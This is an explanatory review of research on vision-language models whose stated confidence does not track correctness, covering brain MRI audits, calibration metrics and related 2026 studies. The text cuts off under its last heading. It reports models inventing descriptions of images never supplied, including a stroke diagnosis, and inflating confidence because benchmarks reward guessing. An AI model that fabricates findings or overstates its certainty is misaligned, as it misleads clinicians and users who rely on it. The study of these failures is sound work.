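# Does the Gap Between Stated Confidence and Correctness in Vision–Language Models Extend Beyond Brain MRI?

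## What the brain MRI audit found and how the gap is measured

Vision–language models (VLMs) are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. A user can show one an X-ray of a wrist, ask a question about it, and ask how sure the model is. The model then gives a number with its answer, usually from 0 to 100, called its stated confidence. Users can get this number without access to the model's internals, so they could accept answers with a stated confidence of 95 and send those at 60 to a person. This works only if answers at 95 are right more often than answers at 60. If they are not, or if the numbers are consistently too high, the model has a confidence-correctness gap.

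Psychologists and machine-learning researchers encountered this problem before VLMs existed. *How to measure metacognition*, a paper on scoring people's judgements of their own performance, quotes the early psychologist Henmon, who found some correlation between confidence and accuracy but still concluded that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that networks' probabilities had come to match their actual accuracy less closely, even as their classification errors fell.

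### The August 2026 audit

Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, looked for the gap in brain magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). These scans suited the study because correct answers were available without new work by doctors. The scanner's records give the sequence, the setting that determines which tissues look bright. The researchers knew the plane of each slice because they had cut it from the volume themselves. Expert tumour outlines, included in the public data, show whether a slice contains a tumour and on which side.

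The exam set holds 4,102 images. 1,350 are slices from 150 patients after treatment for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 are slices from 100 healthy volunteers. The other 70 are controls consisting of ordinary photographs and synthetic noise. A slice counted as tumour-positive if the expert outline covered at least 25 pixels on that slice, so a model was marked correct if it reported no tumour on a tumour-free slice from a glioma patient.

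Each slice came with five questions that a program could grade: which of seven sequences it shows, which of three planes it shows, whether it is a brain MRI, whether a tumour is visible, and on which side any lesion lies. The models chose from options listed in random order and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. All six models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and have between 3 and 12 billion parameters: InternVL2.5-8B, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, Google's Gemma-3-4B and newer Gemma-4-12B, and MedGemma-4B, which is Gemma-3-4B with further training on medical data. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues dropped a seventh model, InternVL2.5-2B, because it produced almost no readable answers.

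The table gives their main results, with confidence rescaled from 0 to 1. Lower values are better for the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, both explained in the worked example below.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Mean confidence on wrong answers | Confidently-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.567 | 0.361 | 0.371 | 0.917 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.514 | 0.361 | 0.355 | 0.844 | 0.357 |
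| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.563 | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.819 | 0.360 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.531 | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.922 | 0.462 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.670 | 0.307 | 0.311 | 0.968 | 0.330 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.571 | 0.381 | 0.389 | 0.949 | 0.428 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.27 to 0.40, and mean confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. Between 33% and 46% of all answers were wrong and had a confidence of at least 0.8. Five of the models answered every multiple-choice question, and Gemma-4-12B answered 99.6% of them.

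For four of the six models, the confidently-wrong rate in the last column is almost the same as the overall error rate. Gemma-4-12B got 33.0% of its answers wrong, and 33.0% of its answers were confidently wrong, so practically none of its mistakes came with a confidence below 0.8. For MedGemma-4B the two figures are 42.9% and 42.8%, and they are almost as close for InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Only the Qwen models had a noticeable share of their errors below 0.8, about a quarter for the smaller model and a little over a sixth for the larger.

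Pooled accuracy mixes questions of very different difficulty, so the audit also reports balanced accuracy for each question, which is the average of a model's accuracy on the images for each correct answer. On the tumour question, 3,118 of the 3,958 gradable images show no tumour, so a model that always answers "no" is right 79% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The general-purpose models told brains from other images with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 0.99. Every model scored between 0.23 and 0.35 on identifying the side of the lesion, where guessing gives 0.25. Scores on tumour presence fell in between, at 0.45 to 0.67.

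Sabbaghziarani and colleagues give the most weight to two comparisons within the panel. In the first, Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when wrong. They do not treat this as a general effect of model size, because Gemma-4-12B also differs from the other models in feeding image patches straight into the language model, without a separate vision encoder. The second compares MedGemma-4B with Gemma-3-4B, the model it was built from. Medical training raised balanced accuracy on tumour presence from 0.46 to 0.58, but MedGemma-4B became much worse at recognising non-brain images (0.66), and its confidence on wrong answers rose from 0.922 to 0.949. This second comparison is only a case study, because it covers one pair of models and the vision encoder changed along with the training data.

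The authors list further limits. Each model saw a single two-dimensional slice, whereas a radiologist would scroll through the whole volume and compare sequences. The tumour labels come from outlines that experts drew on the full study, and no radiologist checked whether the tumour is visible in the displayed slice. Both scan collections are public, so the models may have seen the images in training. The 70 controls are too few for firm estimates, since an observed share of one half has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The panel also includes none of the most capable models available at the time, although the paper presents its result as a failure of frontier multimodal systems.

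### The metrics on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a stated confidence of 0.9 and five with a stated confidence of 0.6. Its mean confidence is 0.75. It gets four of the first five right and two of the other five, so its accuracy is 0.6.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. To compute ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence (the audit uses ten bins of equal width), takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

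$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. In the example, the upper bin has accuracy 0.8 at confidence 0.9, and the lower bin has accuracy 0.4 at confidence 0.6. The distances are therefore 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two distances, 0.15.

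The Brier score compares confidence with correctness one answer at a time. It takes the difference between the stated confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, squares it, and averages the squares over all answers. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the score is 0.225. All six models in the audit scored worse than 0.25, which is the score a model would get by always stating 0.5, regardless of how many answers were right.

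Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines AUROC as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence gives no information about which answers are right. The example has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

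The confidently-wrong rate is the share of answered items that are wrong and have a stated confidence of at least 0.8. One of the ten answers meets both conditions, so the rate is 0.1. The 0.8 threshold is a crude convention, because a model whose stated confidence is always 0.79 has a rate of zero however many of its answers are wrong.

Abstention means declining to answer. If the ten answers came from an exam of twelve questions, and the model wrote "I don't know" on the other two, it abstained on 17% of items. Its coverage, which the audit defines as the share of items it answers, is 83%. Abstaining is useful only on the right items, so Sabbaghziarani and colleagues scored it on the non-brain controls. Appropriate abstention there ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 0.75 for Gemma-4-12B. The model with the highest confidence on its errors therefore also had the highest rate of appropriate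 abstention, so a model's stated confidence still has to be checked separately from its refusal rate. Some tests include abstention in their scoring. In RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark covered in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, "I don't know" earns zero points, while a confident wrong diagnosis loses as many points as a confident right one gains.

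A deferral gate accepts answers whose stated confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of items whose answers the gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.8, the example gate accepts answers to five of the ten items, and one of those answers is wrong. Coverage is therefore 0.5 and selective risk is 0.2, compared with an error rate of 0.4 without the gate.

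### Level and discrimination are separate

A confidence signal can go wrong in its level (the numbers are too high or too low on average) or in its discrimination (the numbers do not separate right answers from wrong ones). *How to measure metacognition* draws the same line for people, under the names metacognitive bias and metacognitive sensitivity. The Brier score mixes the two, and a standard split known as the Murphy decomposition takes them apart:

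$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

with $a$ for overall accuracy and one bin for each confidence value. For the ten answers this gives 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240, which is 0.225 again. Reliability is a squared cousin of ECE. Resolution measures how far the hit rates at different confidence values spread apart, and it is zero when a model always states the same number.

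That case is worth working through, because real models come close to it. Take a model that writes 95 beside every answer.

| Accuracy of a model that always states 0.95 | ECE | Brier score | Confidently-wrong rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in any row. Only the difficulty of the questions changes, yet ECE goes from a value most engineers would accept to one that looks very poor. If accuracy were exactly 95%, ECE would be zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

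This is a serious problem for comparisons across domains. If a VLM has an ECE of 0.35 on brain MRI and 0.10 on street scenes, its confidence may be equally uninformative in both, and the ECE may be lower on street scenes only because they are easier for the model. An ECE from a new domain is hard to interpret without the accuracy in that domain, and preferably an AUROC too.

The audit's figures show how close a real model can get to the constant case. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE. Gemma-4-12B had an accuracy of 0.670 and an ECE of 0.307, so its mean stated confidence was at most 0.977. A model with the same accuracy that wrote 97.7 beside every answer would have the same ECE and a Brier score of 0.315, compared with Gemma-4-12B's 0.311. Gemma-4-12B's mean confidence was 0.968 on wrong answers, so it can have been at most about 0.981 on right answers, little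 more than one point higher on the 100-point scale. For the other five models, the same calculation gives upper limits on this difference between half a point (MedGemma-4B) and six points (Qwen2.5-VL-3B). These limits assume that all the figures for a model come from the same pool of answers.

Those differences are small, given that the general-purpose models nearly always recognise a brain but do little better than guess at the side of a lesion. A model would show much larger differences if its stated confidence were simply lower on the kinds of question it handles badly. The calculation also explains the slight calibration benefit of medical training. MedGemma-4B's ECE is 0.023 lower than Gemma-3-4B's, while its accuracy is 0.040 higher. The improvement therefore comes entirely from accuracy, and stated confidence appears to have risen.

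However, the audit does not report an AUROC. A model could state 98 whenever it is right and 97 whenever it is wrong, which would separate right from wrong answers perfectly with a one-point difference. That would be odd behaviour, but averages cannot rule it out. The audit therefore leaves little doubt that average stated confidence fails to match accuracy. It also suggests that confidence probably fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but does not measure this.

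Experiments that report both ECE and AUROC show how far the two can diverge. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, on photographs of food degraded in six ways, including blur, glare and darkness. Under the most severe darkening, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22 while mean stated confidence stayed at 0.87. ECE, which was roughly between 0.02 and 0.12 in most conditions, rose to 0.65, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. AUROC for stated confidence was around 0.5 in most conditions, but some of those values are weaker evidence than they appear. The value of 0.49 on clean images rests on a single wrong answer, because the model was 99% accurate on 100 photographs. The darkest condition produced about 78 errors, far more than any other, and its AUROC was 0.68 (95% interval 0.54 to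 0.80). Stated confidence was nearly constant, but it still carried a little information about correctness in the condition where its level was furthest off.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a related study of image degradation, found an even starker contrast between ECE and AUROC. One model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. On the same answers, its token probability, the probability the model assigns internally to the words of its answer, had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95. Choosing by ECE would therefore favour stated confidence, even though token probability was much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. For text-only language models, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable difference in ECE between stated confidence (0.036), an internal signal (0.037) and a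 behavioural consensus signal (0.043), but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. That ratio is only a rough guide because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.

AUROC is the better tool for comparing domains, but differences in task difficulty can still affect it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, uses it because it does not depend on accuracy or on ECE. Mathematically, AUROC does stay the same if a test gains more wrong answers with the same spread of confidence as the old ones, but harder questions usually change that spread. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, a study of whether people who judge themselves well on one task also do so on others, warns that AUROC does not control for task performance and can produce spurious links between domains. In the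 extreme case, a model guesses at random, and no confidence signal can identify which guesses are right because only luck decides. Something close to this may hold for the lesion-side question in the audit. If so, the model's error there would be stating confidence far above 0.25, and a low AUROC would not be evidence of poor self-knowledge. This is another reason to report accuracy alongside AUROC, and comparisons are most reliable between tasks that are about equally hard for a model.

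A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful gate either. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares nine confidence signals on three sets of medical image questions. It measures the share of answers each signal could accept with a statistical guarantee of at most 20% errors. On one set, two signals with almost equal AUROC (0.627 and 0.625) could accept 2.1% and 7.1% of answers. On another, the signal with the lowest ECE (3.1%) could accept fewer answers than two simple scores that are not probabilities. ECE and AUROC average over all answers, while a gate operates on only the most confident ones.

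### Three meanings of "generalises"

Whether the brain MRI result generalises can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence of another.

The same models may fail on other images. The audit can't show whether they do, because its only other images are the 70 controls. A test would keep Gemma-4-12B and the rest of the panel but replace the brain slices with chest X-rays, satellite pictures or photographs of machine parts. Because accuracy will differ between the domains, a change in ECE alone would not be enough to answer the question.

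Other models may also fail on the same images. The audit offers some evidence for this, since all six models it tested failed. But five of them come from just two families (three from Gemma, counting its medical variant, and two from Qwen), and all six are small by 2026 standards.

A confidence threshold set in one domain may not hold in another, even if the signal discriminates well in both, because the same score can go with different error rates. A hospital or an inspection firm needs to know whether the threshold holds before it reuses a rule such as "accept everything above 0.8". Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied a fixed threshold of 0.8 to two trained confidence estimators across several models and medical datasets. Where the threshold accepted any answers, the error rate among them exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 combinations. *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports results for a threshold on token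 probability that accepted 90% of answers on clean images. For a model with two billion parameters, 2% of the accepted answers were wrong on clean images and 18% were wrong under strong glare. For a larger model, none of the accepted answers were wrong under glare, but the share accepted fell from 90% to 44%. Both results concern signals other than stated confidence. These signals are fairly good, and there is no obvious reason to expect a threshold on stated confidence, which barely varies, to transfer better.

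Findings so far support three views of how far the gap extends. The first is that it is general, because stated confidence reflects how likely a model is to keep its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right, as Kumaran argues from experiments on language models. The second is that it depends on the population and the task. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and correctness changes sign between glioma patients and healthy volunteers. The third is that the gap shrinks as models improve. The main evidence for this is RadLE 2.0, where, according to The Decoder, the leading closed models came much closer to radiologists than open-weight and medical models did on a score that penalises confident errors.

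## The case that the gap is general

The argument that the gap is general depends on how a model produces its stated confidence. If that process makes little use of the image, the same process would operate on images of a chest X-ray, a flooded street or a weld, and the gap would not be specific to brain MRI. Four studies each support part of this argument, but none makes all of it, and two do not measure stated confidence.

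### Stated confidence follows commitment

Kumaran ran a two-phase test using only text questions. In the first phase, a language model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or by picking one of ten labelled classes. Neither prompt mentions a later decision. In the second phase, the model sees its earlier answer and either commits to it or abstains. A fictitious user receives the answer if the model commits and "I don't know" if it abstains. The design comes from experiments in which a rodent picks a side and then either waits for a reward or leaves to start again.

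The usual wording of such a request is hard for models to misread as a question about how firmly they stand by an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which has a similar design, includes a prompt that lists labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities, and defines them as the probability that the answer is correct.

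Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each set of ratings, one for how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones and one for how well it separates answers the model later commits to from those it withholds. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for commitment was higher by 0.16 on average. The eight models include GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2 Think and a preview of Gemini Flash 3, with Qwen 3 235B counted twice because it ran both with and without written-out reasoning. Token probability predicted commitment about as well as it predicted correctness.

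Kumaran points out that this comparison proves less than it seems to. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstained whenever the estimate was below 60, confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for and tested what was left, then did the same with the two measures swapped. The table gives median AUROCs for the four models that answer without reasoning, on two datasets, using the labelled ratings.

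| What is left over | AUROC for commitment | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing token probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, after removing stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

So the part of stated confidence that token probability does not already contain predicts whether the model will abstain, but not whether its answer is correct. Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate commitment signal, because noise should predict neither. But if the model abstains by applying a threshold to the same noisy estimate, the noise helps determine when it abstains, and the leftover would look much like the first row. The "commitment signal" may therefore just be noise that persists from one prompt to the next. The distinction matters little for the confidence-correctness gap, since a user gets no extra information about correctness in either case.

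Evidence from models' internal states makes the stronger reading more plausible. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the internal state of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered and before it had seen the abstention prompt. The classifiers predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the internal state along a direction tied to stated confidence, but not to token probability, changed how often the model abstained. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the confidence representation forms while the model is answering and that the model retrieves it later when asked for a rating. Asking for a confidence rating therefore does not seem to trigger a new check of the answer.

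A result on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, closely resembles the findings of the brain MRI audit. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, and none of the four non-reasoning models answered even half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly.

Stated confidence can still carry information about correctness. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 across the 46 combinations, and Kumaran explicitly does not claim that it carries none. The leftover analysis is weaker for reasoning models. Their uncertainty is spread along a chain of written steps, so the probability of the final answer token captures less of it. Stated confidence was better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both.

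### Changing what the model wrote about the image

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a VLM's stated confidence depends on what the model has just written. It mainly studies the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the successor to the Qwen models in the brain MRI audit. The model describes what it sees, reasons towards an answer, gives the answer and states a confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then replace one part (the description, the reasoning or the answer), keep the rest, and elicit the confidence again. If the confidence depends on the replaced text, it should change.

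To detect movement, they record the probability the model assigns to each of the eleven possible numbers, and compare the two resulting distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{c} P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_{c} Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the probabilities of stating confidence $c$ before and after the replacement. JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Yang and colleagues count a value of 0.1 or less as practically no change. For example, if a model puts 80% of its probability on 9 and 20% on 8, and a replacement changes this to 45% and 55%, JSD is just under 0.1 and mean confidence falls from 8.8 to 8.45. But JSD ignores the distance between the numbers. If the lower option were 2 instead of 8, JSD would be the same, but mean confidence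 would fall from 7.6 to 5.15.

On four sets of visual maths problems, replacing the description left JSD at or below 0.1 in about 40% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter model. The share was 18–23% for the reasoning and 58–72% for the answer. The larger model was less sensitive to its description, with JSD at or below 0.1 in 64–73% of cases.

These shares need careful interpretation because a small change in confidence is sometimes appropriate. The model that wrote the replacement descriptions was instructed to stay consistent with the image and keep the same answer, and two accurate descriptions of one diagram should produce similar confidence. The result for replaced answers is harder to justify, because the confidence distribution hardly changed in most cases even though a different final answer followed the same image and reasoning.

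A second experiment avoids the problem by planting errors. Yang and colleagues took correct outputs for ten benchmarks and made copies with exactly one mistake each, such as a wrong count in the description, an arithmetic slip in the reasoning or a wrong final answer. Mean confidence was only about 6 points out of 100 higher for the correct version with the smaller model, and 8 points higher with the larger. Errors in the description had the least effect. This may be partly because the errors were hard to spot. The typical edit to a description changed 1.6% of its words, and another VLM, asked to find the flawed version in each pair, succeeded only about three times in four. VL-Calibration, a training method that greatly reduces ECE, did not make the models more sensitive to the errors on average.

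The researchers also elicited the model's confidence just before and just after phrases that suggested self-doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". For the 4-billion-parameter model, confidence moved by no more than 2 points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases and showed no general downward shift. A drop is not always warranted, though, because a recheck can end in a successful correction. When the researchers blocked the model from attending to its description and reasoning, leaving only the answer visible, mean confidence fell by 4 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger.

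These results suggest that stated confidence in these models depends mostly on something other than the particular description and reasoning in their context. The image may still influence it, since the image stayed available throughout. The evidence is also narrow, because most of the questions are mathematical, the models are small, and the one check on a different architecture, InternVL3.5-8B, used a language model from the same Qwen family.

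### Tests that reward guessing

If stated confidence follows commitment, it matters why models commit to answers so readily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

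The remedy they propose shows how much depends on the scoring rule. Tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With probability $p$ of being right, answering has a positive expected score exactly when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t.$$

At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses 4 points on average. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. RadLE 2.0 penalizes confident errors on the same principle.

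This argument concerns whether a model guesses or abstains, and it does not directly explain how sure the model says it is when asked. A student who guesses on every question can still write "30% sure" in the margin. Explaining inflated confidence also requires Kumaran's result. The combined argument is that training rewards commitment and stated confidence follows commitment, so stated confidence ends up high nearly everywhere. Neither Kumaran nor Kalai and colleagues make this argument. Kumaran suggests, without testing it, that training may reward confidence-like signals that govern a model's style, caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness.

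Kalai and colleagues reproduce one result that supports a role for training. Before reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward preferred outputs, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. Afterwards, they matched it less closely. But these were token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so this evidence is also indirect.

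There is better evidence that models tend not to signal guesses in ordinary prose. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of text models, found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and that the presence and strength of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Some of the questions left out what they referred to, so a model had to assume a referent in order to answer. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context.

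However, the incentive has not produced models that answer every question. When Kumaran explicitly gave the four non-reasoning models the option to abstain, they did so on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, and always more often after wrong answers than after right ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, also says that hallucinations (plausible but false statements) are not inevitable, because models can abstain. A gap that comes from grading could be widespread today and still disappear once developers change what they reward.

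### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

A blunter test of whether a VLM's answers depend on evidence is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from brain MRI and chest X-rays to birds, circuits and satellite views, and sent them without any images. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt or noting that the image is absent.

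Every model tested produced mirages in more than 60% of cases on average. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025 and since superseded. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that there were twelve models and that the effect appeared in all 20 disciplines and was particularly strong in medicine. However, each category had only ten questions, so a single answer changes a model's rate in that category by ten percentage points, and the ranking of fields is rough.

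When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to check an MRI scan for signs of a stroke but supplied no image, it named the type of scan, described a large bright area in the left half of the brain and diagnosed a stroke. In a separate test, they asked the same model for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without supplying any, and it reported disease far more often than normal findings. The prompt in that test included the line "number of image attachments: 1", so the model was misled about whether it had been given an image.

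Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, with medical benchmarks at the high end. This overstates what the models know, because chance contributes a good deal. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, on which random guessing would get about half right. Still, on the same questions without images, GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it wasn't told.

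The mirage rate measures how often a model answers without evidence and without hedging, not how confident it says it is. GPT-5 judged the answers by looking for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty, and the models were never asked to rate their confidence numerically. A model that invented a stroke might still have given a low rating, such as 20, if asked. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in ordinary chat interfaces than through developer APIs. They describe their account of the internal mechanism as an inference.

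*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a reason to expect the behaviour in any domain. Developers usually build a VLM on a language model already trained extensively on text. When they then train it on images and questions, the text side starts near its best performance, so there is little pressure to learn from the image. Where the question reveals much of the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a training loss as one that uses it. But the consequences are uneven across the paper's ten domains, where seeing the image raised models' accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to 77 percentage points.

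### What a shared mechanism would predict

If the argument is right, a VLM should behave much like the model that always states a confidence of 0.95, with an AUROC near 0.5 in every domain and an ECE that depends on how hard the questions are. Results that Yang and colleagues reproduce for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fit this prediction well. The table shows four of their ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | ECE | AUROC |
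|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Photographs, with questions that need general knowledge | 0.022 | 0.584 |
| MathVista | Mixed mathematical and visual reasoning | 0.254 | 0.566 |
| DynaMath | Systematically varied maths problems | 0.423 | 0.513 |
| MathVision | Competition maths | 0.794 | 0.501 |

ECE varies by a factor of 36, but confidence is a poor guide to correctness throughout, with AUROC between 0.42 and 0.62 on all ten benchmarks. The exact levels are uncertain because the same paper reports an average AUROC for the larger model of 0.56 in its main results and 0.66 in another comparison. The benchmarks test general ability, so they show that the gap exists outside MRI but not how large it is in any field where errors have serious consequences.

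The practical harm also depends on the model's accuracy. A deferral gate based on an uninformative number accepts an effectively random sample of answers, so its selective risk equals the overall error rate at every threshold. At Gemma-4-12B's accuracy in the brain MRI audit, a gate that accepted 10,000 answers would let through about 3,300 mistakes. At 99% accuracy, it would let through 100. The confidence is equally useless in both cases, but at 99% accuracy a user may reasonably decide that no gate is needed, provided that single errors do little harm.

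That reassurance depends on the model using the images to reach its answers. Asadi and colleagues removed from a microscopy benchmark every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Some of this drop is an artefact, because the filter also removes questions the model got right by luck. But a model that does well on a benchmark by picking up hints in the wording may do much worse for a user whose question contains no hints.

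The argument also allows for exceptions. In Kumaran's data, stated confidence predicted correctness better in the same combinations where it predicted commitment better. If a model mostly commits to an answer when it is right, confidence that tracks commitment will also help predict correctness, and this may well happen in some visual domains. The strongest evidence against the general view would be a domain where the same models have middling accuracy but their stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones well. A shared tendency to state high confidence also does not obviously explain why the correlation between confidence and correctness would change sign between two groups of people scanned with the same technology.

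## The case that the gap depends on the population and the task

A model's stated confidence can be higher on right answers in one group of people and higher on wrong answers in another, even if the model treats both groups identically. This only requires the model to state higher confidence for one answer than for the other. Suppose it states 97 whenever it reports a tumour and 90 whenever it reports none. The answers at 97 are usually right among slices that mostly show tumours, but always wrong among healthy people. *Answer or Defer?*, the follow-up to the brain MRI audit, provides the main evidence that real VLMs do something like this.

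### A deferral gate on patients and on healthy volunteers

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues took the six models from the August 2026 audit and added two that write out their reasoning before answering, GLM-4.6V-Flash (9 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion). They kept only the question a hospital would act on, whether a slice shows a tumour or other gross abnormality. Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 come from 150 glioma patients. Expert outlines mark an abnormality on 840 of these and none on the other 366. The remaining 2,682 slices come from 100 healthy volunteers and count as negative. The share of positive slices, or case mix, is 70% for the patients and zero for the volunteers.

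The researchers measured how many patient slices a deferral gate could accept while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%, 10% or 20%. They tried every threshold and picked the best one after seeing which answers were right. This makes the gate look better than it would in a hospital, which has to fix its threshold in advance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues certify their threshold statistically for this reason.

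Even with this advantage, no threshold met the 5% limit for any of the eight models. At a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. A correction such as temperature scaling would not change this, because it stretches or compresses the confidence values but preserves their order, so the possible thresholds would still produce the same sets of answers.

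The results are very different for the healthy volunteers. Every "yes" is wrong for them, so the error rate without a gate equals the share of "yes" answers. That share is 4.3% for InternVL2.5-8B, which meets the 5% limit without deferring any slices, and 16.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which meets the 20% limit the same way. But in patients, InternVL2.5-8B finds only 42% of the abnormal slices, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B finds 4%. A hospital that checked its gate only on healthy brains could choose a model because it rarely reports an abnormality.

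Stated confidence also gives little warning about small lesions, which the models miss most often. The models found between 3% and 46% of lesions covering 0.25 to 1 square centimetre of the slice, and most did much better on large ones. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice the share of the largest lesions that it found of the smallest, but its mean confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Gemma-4-12B's mean confidence rose from 0.93 to 0.95, which may reflect more "yes" answers rather than greater certainty about what it saw. Its "yes" answers carry about 6.5 points more confidence than its "no" answers, so answering "yes" on an extra 30% of slices would by itself raise the average by two points.

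### Splitting the correlation by answer

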